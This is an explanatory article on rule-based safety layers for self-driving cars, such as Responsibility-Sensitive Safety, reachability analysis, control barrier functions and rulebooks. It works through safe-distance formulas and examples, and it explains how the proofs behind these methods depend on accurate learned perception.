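# Rule-based safety layers in self-driving cars and their dependence on learned perception

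## How does a self-driving car get from sensor data to a decision?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Before the software can choose a path, it has to identify what surrounds the car. Developers mostly use neural networks for this, which are programs that learn from examples how to turn sensor data into a description of the road. This approach, called learned perception, works well most of the time, but nobody can list in advance every situation in which it will fail.

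Many developers therefore add a safety layer, a separate check that compares each proposed manoeuvre with explicit rules, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and can veto or change it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Engineers can prove properties of a short list of rules that they cannot prove of a network with millions of parameters. But the distance that a rule checks usually comes from such a network, so how much the proof is worth on a real road depends on how accurate that estimate is.

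### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Cars described as "self-driving" differ a good deal in who has to catch a mistake. The usual scale, from the engineering association SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the more advanced form of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, while the human driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system also watches the road and handles its own failures, for instance by stopping the car. It does so only inside its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds its makers specified. The international standards body ISO (2022) uses the same scale and lists the operational design domain as limited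 at every level from 1 to 4.

An automation level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 a minute later on the slip road. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's job. SAE's levels describe roles rather than conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver may notice that the perception system has missed a lorry, but no passenger in a Level 4 car has that task.

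### One braking car, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway, 45 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the car in front starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. Self-driving cars traditionally handle this with a modular stack, which divides the software into perception, prediction, planning and control modules that pass defined data between them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of driving software, describes the same sequence.

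Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. These outputs don't label objects, so learned perception has to find the car in front, assign it to a lane, and estimate its position and speed. When that car starts braking, there is very little evidence of it at first. In the first tenth of a second, the gap shrinks by about three centimetres. After a full second, the gap has shrunk by three metres and the car in front is 6 metres per second slower.

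The result is the perceived state, the car's estimate of lanes, signals and road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it the sensing state. They include fixed things, such as lanes, speed limits and fences that block the view, and changing things, such as vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, cones and a mattress that has fallen off a truck. Each vehicle has a bounding box (a rectangular outline), a speed and an acceleration. Detailed maps often supply some of the fixed information, so the networks have less to work out.

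The prediction system uses the perceived state to forecast where other road users will be over the next several seconds, for example whether the car in front is slowing a little for a bend or stopping. The planner then chooses the path and speed to follow. In the Mobileye design, it makes a new choice every 100 milliseconds, each time planning a path about ten seconds long. It has roughly ten thousand options, which resemble a driving instructor's directions, such as "stay two seconds behind that car" or "move to the centre of the second lane". It scores them on factors such as comfort, route and desired speed, and picks the best. Control software turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes, and the sequence repeats with new sensor data.

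The safety layer sits between the planner and control, and receives the planner's proposed manoeuvre and the perceived state. If the car ahead is forecast to brake lightly, the planner may propose holding speed for another half second. A rule like those of RSS does not use that forecast. It uses the reported gap and both cars' reported speeds to calculate whether the car could still stop in time if the one in front braked hard, and imposes braking if it could not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant such constraints for extreme cases and wanted a planner good enough that the car would seldom need them.

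In this arrangement, the safety layer receives the perceived state rather than the camera images. If the car in front is missing from that state, the planner will not slow down for it, and the safety rule has no gap to check. The car can then hit the one in front even though the planner and the safety layer are both working correctly. Engineers can give the safety layer its own sensors, but this helps only to the extent that they fail at different times from the first set.

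An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to go from sensor data to a path or to steering and braking commands, so it may not produce a perceived state that a rule could read. Developers turned to this approach partly because separately built modules fit together badly. For example, a perception module can score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many end-to-end systems keep a good deal of internal structure, and that they count as end-to-end because their parts train together toward the final driving behaviour. Some therefore still produce a list of objects that a rule could read. Others do not, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts the difficulty of interpreting them as a significant drawback. The modular stack has the advantage here because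 its data passes between modules in a form that engineers can inspect and a rule can use.

### Four kinds of perception error

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort sensing errors into four kinds. The simplest is the false negative, in which the system misses an object. On the motorway, this would mean that the perceived state lacks the braking car. The danger depends on how long the error lasts. If the system misses a slower car 100 metres ahead but detects it in the next cycle, 100 milliseconds later, the passengers will not notice any difference. If it misses the car for several seconds, the result can be a collision.

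A false positive is an object in the perceived state that is not on the road. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. This risks a rear-end collision, because the driver behind has no reason to expect the car in front to slow.

In an inaccurate measurement, the system detects an object but gets its position or speed wrong. The RSS paper gives an example in which a small error reverses the correct decision. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at 3 metres per second squared or more (30² divided by twice 150). If the vehicle is on the side of the road, strong braking is unnecessary. The two positions may be only five metres apart, an error of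 about 3.3% of the distance, which would pass as good accuracy on most tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure sideways position relative to the lane, because a small error in ordinary coordinates can put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

The last kind of error is inaccurate semantics, where the system detects a real object in the right place but mistakes its meaning. The standard example is reading a red traffic light as green. These errors, too, vary in seriousness. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, suggest that a car might tolerate reading a green light as yellow, but that the developer would want a guarantee that it never confuses green with red.

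These categories describe the outcome of each mistake but not its likelihood. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as a kind of measurement that assigns a probability to each possible state. For example, the algorithm may assign some probability to a pedestrian walking when the pedestrian is standing still. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the car is perceiving. Slight roughness in the road surface affects only comfort, while a big pothole affects safety. They trace the uncertainty to seven sources, including training data that omits some situations, human labellers who disagree about what an image shows, and sensors that are slightly misaligned on the finished car. A rule that uses a single number for the gap ahead ignores this uncertainty unless it includes a margin for it.

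### Broken parts and parts that work as designed

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a chip that fails or a software bug that stops the brake command from going out. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe, and sets out how to keep faults from making the vehicle depart from it.

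The false alarm over the road sign falls outside that standard because no hardware failed and the code ran as written. The system was not good enough at telling signs from vehicles. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF, covers hazards like this one, which arise because the specification left something out or a component's performance falls short. ISO names the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. It calls the circumstance that sets off the hazard, here the misleading sign, a triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 2 driver falling asleep.

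Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew a similar line in 2017, five years before the first full edition of ISO 21448. They called the second kind "nominal safety" and complained that no standard for it existed. Their term is narrower, since it concerns whether the car makes sound decisions when hardware and software run without error, while ISO 21448 also covers inadequate perception. The problems ISO 21448 covers are harder for the safety layer than those in the other standard, because a failed sensor may be detectable when it sends nothing, whereas a wrong perceived state can look exactly like a right one.

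### Recorded data and the closed loop

Engineers can test perception on recorded drives by comparing the network's output with what was really there and counting the mistakes. Driving decisions are harder to test this way because on the road each action changes what the sensors record next, which engineers call a closed loop. In a test on recorded data, called an open-loop test, the software's choices have no effect on the next frame.

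An open-loop test runs a planner on recorded driving, so each new frame shows the view from the original driver's position, whatever the planner chose. If the planner steers ten centimetres too far left at every step, the test records an error of ten centimetres each time. On the road, if nothing corrects the error, the car is a metre out of place after ten steps. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and the ability to recover as things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

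The common open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work by Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between this score and closed-loop driving quality. In the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, the top method on the open-loop ranking did poorly once its own actions fed back into the test. The newer paper also finds no correlation for this distance score, though it covers only seven methods and the result depends on which open-loop score is used. Open-loop tests remain popular because they are orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop tests and easy to repeat.

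Simulators allow closed-loop testing without risking anyone's life. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs recorded street scenes and then alters them to provoke unsafe behaviour. Planners with strong open-loop scores do not always perform well in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also had doubts about simulators, because showing that a simulator matches reality for one planner does not show that it will for the next. A new planner might do something odd that confuses human drivers in ways the simulator leaves out.

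They worried less about perception, which they thought engineers could validate on recordings. In a footnote, they conceded that the car's own actions may change how its sensors view the scene, and proposed artificially varying the data to address this. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it is still an assumption. A car that brakes late will see the vehicle ahead from distances that careful human drivers seldom recorded.

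### If the input is right, the output is safe

Nobody can check every situation that a car might meet. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu point out that a modest colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can have 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible values. To get around this, they use assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits a system into parts and proves something about each part under stated assumptions about the others.

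Their example is an emergency braking system at a traffic light, where a neural network reports the colour. The goal is that whenever the light is red, the car comes to a stop within three seconds. (They leave out the distance to the light to keep things simple.) They divide this into two claims:

1. Whenever the network reports red, the brakes and the vehicle bring the speed to zero within three seconds.
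2. Whenever the light is red, the network reports red.

If both claims hold, the goal follows without anyone having to analyse the network and the brakes together. The first claim concerns ordinary software and physics, for which engineers have mature tools. The second concerns the network, and the proofs for it are only partial, each covering a small region of images close to ones the network already classifies correctly. Outside those regions, a proposed monitor would detect the unfamiliar input and trigger a fail-safe action. The result is a conditional guarantee, a proof of safety that holds only if its listed assumptions hold.

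Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, study an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. They first assume perfect perception, which exposes any mistakes in the controller alone. Then they calculate the weakest, or least restrictive, assumption about perception that still keeps the aircraft safe. They judge it infeasible to prove that the real network and camera satisfy this assumption, and instead propose using it to monitor the network's output during operation.

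The same division applies to the braking car on the motorway. School physics is enough to work out whether the following car can stop in time, given the true gap, the true speeds and some limits on how hard each car can brake. RSS supplies a proof of that kind, but the proof doesn't establish whether the perceived gap is the true one.

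## What does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prove?

RSS comes with a proof that a car following its rules will never cause a crash, as long as certain assumptions hold. The car could still be in a crash it didn't cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy motorway with others on every side. If those cars close in, it has nowhere to go, and the only way to rule this out would be to keep it off any road with more than two lanes.

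Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care in tort law (the law of compensation for harm), under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case. RSS is meant to define it numerically, in a way that agrees with human judgement and still lets the car drive normally. A rule that allowed a lane change only when no other driver had to adjust would be too strict, because the car would block traffic. Engineers must also be able to prove that a car complies, which is difficult if a harmless-looking move now can make a crash unavoidable much later.

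RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Never run into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Wait for others to yield, even with the right of way.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

### The safe distance behind another car

The first rule is the easiest to formalise. Suppose one car follows another on a single-lane road. The safe distance is the smallest gap that avoids a collision in the worst case that RSS allows for, in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes less hard until it stops. The formula is:

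d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_minbrake) − v_f² / (2 a_maxbrake)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts braking.
- a_accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- a_minbrake is the least braking the rear car must apply after that.
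- a_maxbrake is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

As an example, two cars are both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 3, a_minbrake = 4 and a_maxbrake = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 12.5 metres during the response time, plus 0.4 metres because it may be accelerating. It then brakes from 26.5 metres per second, which takes 87.8 metres. The front car needs 39.1 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 61.6 metres, or about two and a half seconds of driving at that speed.

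This is a long gap for real traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark, while discussing a different rule, that motorway drivers often follow at gaps of much less than one and a half seconds. The braking car in the previous section, 45 metres behind another at 30 metres per second, would need 83 metres with these settings. A safety layer using them would have been braking before the car in front did anything.

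The result depends heavily on a_maxbrake. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed. The last column gives how many cars per hour could use one lane if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| a_maxbrake (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.6 m | 1.9 s | about 1,700 |
| 8 | 61.6 m | 2.5 s | about 1,360 |
| 10 | 69.4 m | 2.8 s | about 1,220 |
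| unlimited | 100.7 m | 4.0 s | about 860 |

Assuming a higher limit on the front car's braking protects the rear car against more drivers, since fewer will brake harder than expected, but it also leaves less room on the road. With no limit, the rule treats the front car as if it were already stationary. The rear car's own braking matters even more. If it committed to braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance would fall to 17.7 metres, but its interventions would be much harsher.

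### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the rear car must then make the proper response. For up to ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a_accel. After that, it must brake at a_minbrake or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than a_maxbrake.

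The first part of the proof shows that the formula is correct. In the worst case, the front car brakes harder than the rear car, so after their speeds match, the rear car is faster until both have stopped, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when both cars have stopped. The cars are apart at the beginning, and the formula is the condition for them to be apart at the end.

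The second part extends this to a whole drive by induction, which means proving a claim for the first stretch of time and then showing that it carries over from each stretch to the next:

1. A car that has not yet moved cannot have hit anyone from behind. It may start only when the gap is safe, so the drive begins in a safe situation.
2. From any safe moment, one possibility is that the gap stays safe for the rest of the drive. Then there is no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it could close completely. Otherwise, there is a first moment when the gap becomes unsafe.
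3. At that moment, the gap is still as long as the safe distance, so the first part of the proof applies. If the car makes the proper response, it cannot hit the car in front before the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
4. If the gap is safe again, the argument goes back to step 2. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before driving off, and the argument goes back to step 2 from there.

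None of these steps depends on how the planner chose its path. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as something makes the car brake when the rule requires it.

### Checking one car at a time

A proof about two cars would be of little use on a real road if the responses required for different neighbours could conflict, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to prevent this. On a straight road, each car ahead places an upper limit on the acceleration of the car behind it. If one limit allows acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared and another requires braking at 4, the car brakes at 4, which satisfies both. The software can check each neighbour separately, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

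A car in the middle of a queue must also brake no harder than a_maxbrake because of the car behind it. With the example's values, it must brake at 4 or more for the car ahead and at 8 or less for the car behind, and it can always do both.

If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached quickly from behind, the proof would need a different method. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to slow down and speed up at the same time, so the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

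### Sideways gaps, right of way and hidden road users

RSS handles sideways movement in a similar way. The safe sideways distance is the room two cars need if each drifts towards the other during the response time and then corrects itself, plus a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight. If two cars are side by side with no sideways speed, and both drift and correct at 1 metre per second squared with a half-second response time, they need half a metre plus the margin. RSS measures these positions relative to the lane, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways.

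Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. The situation is therefore dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the one that became unsafe last determines the response. When a car drifts towards one beside it, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the drifting car must stop drifting. When a car closes in on another in its lane, the rear car must brake.

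If another driver keeps drifting, rule five requires the car to take evasive action when it can, even if it did nothing wrong. The car plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will continue roughly as before. The manoeuvre must not break the car's own limits towards anyone else.

At junctions, routes have priorities. A car on the minor road is at a safe distance if it could still stop before entering the major road, so the car on the major road can then drive normally. A green light only gives priority, so a driver with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if there is enough room to stop. Pedestrians have their own parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing on a residential street who could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second before slowing at the same rate. That person could cover half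 a metre, so a car has to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. Someone who kept walking would leave the circle, and the car would then have to respond to the new situation.

Hidden road users are harder to handle, because the car has to limit its speed for something it can't see. A driver leaving a side road could never pull out if they had to assume that a car might come from behind a building at any speed. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay below a reasonable speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority.

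Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not require a car to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden by the vehicle in front. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought it unrealistic to require that much room. The car may instead assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle swerves away at the last moment, the car behind might hit the obstacle without having broken any rule.

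### What the theorem covers

The rear-end proof shows that a car that makes the proper response will not hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than a_maxbrake. The broader result, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", is that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules, including during lane changes, at junctions and around hidden road users. The proof for hidden road users considers only two that a third road user hides from each other. For a building or a fence, the argument seems to rest on the speed limits in the previous paragraphs.

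The broader result assumes that all vehicles comply with the rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) acknowledges that this assumption may be false, which could undermine the proof's value, but replies that the rules are reasonable to follow and that a safety layer can enforce them. This is a good answer for automated cars, but human drivers have no safety layer, and they will drive most of the cars on the road for a long time.

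Even the rear-end proof, which covers everything the two cars could do within the limits, assumes that the front car will brake no harder than a_maxbrake, that the rear car's brakes and tyres can deliver a_minbrake, and that the software will react within ρ. The table shows what happens in the running example if one of these assumptions fails while everything else is at the worst the limits allow. The rear car starts 61.6 metres behind, exactly at the safe distance.

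| What goes wrong | Gap that would have been needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 69.4 m | 7.9 m/s (28 km/h) |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 85.4 m | 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 90.9 m | 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) |

The proof also takes the perceived state as correct.

### Hasuo's logic and the machine-checked proofs

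Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restated RSS as a problem in logic. He describes each rule as a condition, which the car can check immediately from current positions and speeds, paired with a proper response. A proof establishes that the response will be safe if the car starts it while the condition is true, so the car can use current measurements to establish that the response will be safe.

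Hasuo also separates what each car may assume from what it must guarantee, as in the traffic-light example in the previous section. A car may assume that others drive responsibly, and in return it must drive responsibly itself. Hasuo can prove safety for the single-lane rule, but he argues for responsibility only informally, because principles such as not cutting in recklessly have no exact definition.

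The proof does not cover every physically possible event. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. A more ordinary example would be the front car hitting a stationary lorry, which would stop it much faster than its brakes could.

Each rule covers one type of situation, such as a single lane or a crossing, so a proof for every road would need a very long list of rules. Hasuo thinks compiling it would take enormous effort, and that it is also hard to prove a complex controller obeys the rules it has. He suggests using RSS in a safety layer instead. The complex software drives while a rule's condition holds, and simple software takes over with the proper response when the condition is about to fail. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) takes the same approach, treating each vehicle as a black box that has to keep to a contract.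 *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) applies a software-engineering method to such designs and their variations. In situations that no rule covers, the complex software drives without a backup.

Hasuo pointed out in 2022 that the existing RSS proofs were done by hand, and that mistakes are easy to imagine in such proofs once the traffic gets complicated. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and must make the proper response when it isn't. They then move according to the equations of motion, and the process repeats any number of times.

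The proof depends on a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every repetition. The statement is that if both cars braked now, the rear one at a_minbrake and the front one at a_maxbrake, the rear car would stop before reaching the front car. It replaces the sequence of safe moments in the original proof and is much shorter.

Strauss and Mitsch report no mistake in the RSS formula. They also prove that if the cars start even slightly closer together than the formula requires, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Both results hold for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Their model explicitly requires a_minbrake to be smaller than a_maxbrake, a condition that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention only in the middle of a proof.

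They left sideways movement for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the proofs do not carry over easily. Their machine-checked proofs of RSS therefore cover only distances along the road, while the rules for cutting in rest on the paper proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* extends mathematical proofs to junctions and reports an experiment in which the resulting condition was safe without being too cautious.

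Strauss and Mitsch then translated their model into Python code and produced monitors that compare a car's behaviour with the model while it drives. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the collision. The proof that the translation is correct has a gap because it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

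### Choosing the numbers

The proof holds for any parameter values, so it can't be used to choose them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them, because the values define what drivers may assume about one another. They suggested that automated cars could have a shorter response time and stronger braking than human drivers.

Measuring how people drive is an alternative, but the results can mislead. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. For each type of situation, they took the highest recorded value as the limit of what was foreseeable. Among 328 cases of a car driving behind another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 metres per second squared, probably only because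 nobody made an emergency stop during the recordings.

The proof would fail if a_maxbrake were set to that figure in the running example. The front car would brake less hard than the rear car, so the gap could be smallest while both were still moving. The formula would give a safe distance of zero, but the rear car could close in by about 2.2 metres before it slowed to the front car's speed. Hasuo quotes more cautious settings from a study of naturalistic driving, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car, and maximum braking of 8 m/s² for the front car. With both cars travelling at 25 metres per second, these give a safe distance of about 50 metres.

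Another complaint is that RSS is too cautious. Hasuo wants rules that permit more, and mentions a version by de Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki that lets the car swerve as well as brake. This allows shorter gaps but requires free space to swerve into. Certad and colleagues describe an earlier study that varied the RSS parameters in the CARLA driving simulator and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety limits. However, simulated drivers may not respond to an assertive car as real ones would.

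Road friction is a more serious problem, because a car on a slippery road may be unable to brake as hard as a_minbrake requires. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model because it would make the equations of motion much harder to solve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered that the parameters can take different values on wet roads, ice and snow, which works if the car identifies the road surface correctly.

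The danger is greatest when the two cars have different grip. If a slippery road limits both cars' braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the example falls to 25.8 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. If only the rear car is on the slippery surface, the safe distance is 90.9 metres. Strauss and Mitsch mention an extension of RSS that uses Newtonian mechanics to account for slopes and road conditions, but it too would need an accurate estimate of the surface under each car.

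IEEE 2846 is the closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published it in April 2022 as *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*. That edition is current, and an amendment, 2846a, adds situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer. The standard is not specific to RSS, and the working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye.

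*Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022) explains that, for each common situation, the standard lists the aspects of other road users' movement for which a developer must assume a limit. Driving behind someone requires only a limit on how hard they might brake, called a_maxbrake in RSS. Driving next to someone requires limits on their sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time, among other things. The limits must be "reasonably foreseeable", meaning that the behaviour is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

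The standard names these quantities but leaves developers to choose the values, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to do so. When the standard came out, IEEE could find only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treats braking harder than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would mean a gap of 69.4 metres in the running example.

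IEEE says on its working group's page that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

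## What other rule-based planners and checkers are in use, and what do they take for granted?

RSS reduces safety to a few minimum distances, each with its own formula. Other methods check safety differently, and some also choose the path. They differ in how much they prove, but all of them take the perceived state as input, and most assume it is correct.

### Computing everywhere another car could be

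Reachability analysis calculates every position another road user could reach over the next few seconds. The software starts from the other car's reported position and speed and assumes limits on how hard it can brake and accelerate. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 25 metres per second and could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3. Its possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second, 22 metres after two, and about 50 metres after three. A planned path passes the check if it stays out of the area that each road user could occupy at each moment.

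These areas grow so quickly that a ten-second plan would almost never pass in traffic. Planners therefore usually check a short stretch of the path followed by an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. If both are clear, the car may drive the short stretch. Before the stretch ends, the software has to find another one with its own emergency manoeuvre. If it can't, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it has already checked. The proof is by induction, as in RSS, because the car starts with a safe way to stop and replaces it only with another safe one.

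The guarantee covers anything that other road users do within the assumed limits. Those limits usually include some traffic rules, since a car that might cross the centre line at any moment would block nearly every plan. The method can also allow for known measurement error by starting from a range of values. If the other car's speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second either way, its area is 6 metres longer after three seconds. But the method computes no area for a car that perception has missed.

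### Limiting how fast a margin can shrink

A control barrier function, h, is a number that the software calculates from the current situation. It is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The car may only use commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. With a large margin, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. The states where h is zero or more therefore form an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system, once inside, never leaves. A safety layer using this method picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed.

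For a car following another, a simple choice for h is the gap minus the distance the car covers in two seconds at its current speed. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind one travelling at 20. Then h is 10 metres, and the inequality allows an acceleration of at most zero, so the car may hold its speed. If the gap is really 52 metres, h is 2 metres and the car has to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Overestimating the gap by eight metres would therefore let the car hold its speed when it needs to brake.

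The guarantee also holds only if a permitted command always exists. If the car ahead were stationary at 52 metres, this function would require braking at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. Engineers therefore have to choose a function that accounts for the car's braking limits, as the RSS safe distance does.

### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia, which makes the computers in many self-driving cars, published the Safety Force Field in 2019. It gives each road user a safety procedure, typically firm braking within the lane, and calculates the space and time the road user would occupy if it started that procedure now. If these regions do not overlap for two cars, both could stop without touching. Once they begin to overlap, each car must reduce the overlap at least as effectively as its safety procedure would.

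For example, two cars approach each other on a single-track road at 15 metres per second, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, each needs 22.5 metres to stop, so both have to start braking when they are 45 metres apart. The method handles braking and steering together, whereas RSS uses separate distances along and across the road. Like RSS, it rules out all collisions only if everyone follows it, and each car needs to know the other's position, speed and shape.

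NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* now promotes a broader safety system called Halos, which the company announced in March 2025. The report's introduction lists an "advanced algorithmic safety layer" among the components but does not explain what the layer computes.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to improve control software on running systems without having to trust the new version. It has a complex controller that normally operates the system, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. The proof covers only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one can have any design. Hasuo's suggestion for using RSS in a safety layer follows this pattern.

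*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement without a formal proof. A neural network drives, and a monitor assigns risk to areas around other vehicles, lane markings and junctions. If the network's path is rated too risky, a planner that optimises against the same risks takes over. In simulated encounters with vehicles running red lights, including emergency vehicles, the combined system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone.

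However, the simulator gave the monitor the true speeds and lanes of other vehicles, a perfect map, and the correct identification of emergency vehicles. The monitor did use the network's own estimates of where other vehicles were. Recognising an ambulance is a large part of what makes these encounters difficult, so the result is better evidence about the switching than about how the system would perform with real perception.

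### Ranking the rules

The methods described so far assume that a safe option exists. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) is about how a car can choose sensibly when every option breaks some rule. nuTonomy, the self-driving company where the team worked, used the approach on its cars.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit could be the time spent above it, and the score for harming people could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Some rules rank above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranking rule less badly. A car can cross a double line to avoid hitting something because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

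A rulebook can leave some of its rules unranked. For example, when a parked car blocks part of the lane, a self-driving car might either squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against staying in lane, both paths are acceptable and the developer can choose. Ranking either rule above the other settles the choice, and each ranking produced the expected path in nuTonomy's planner.

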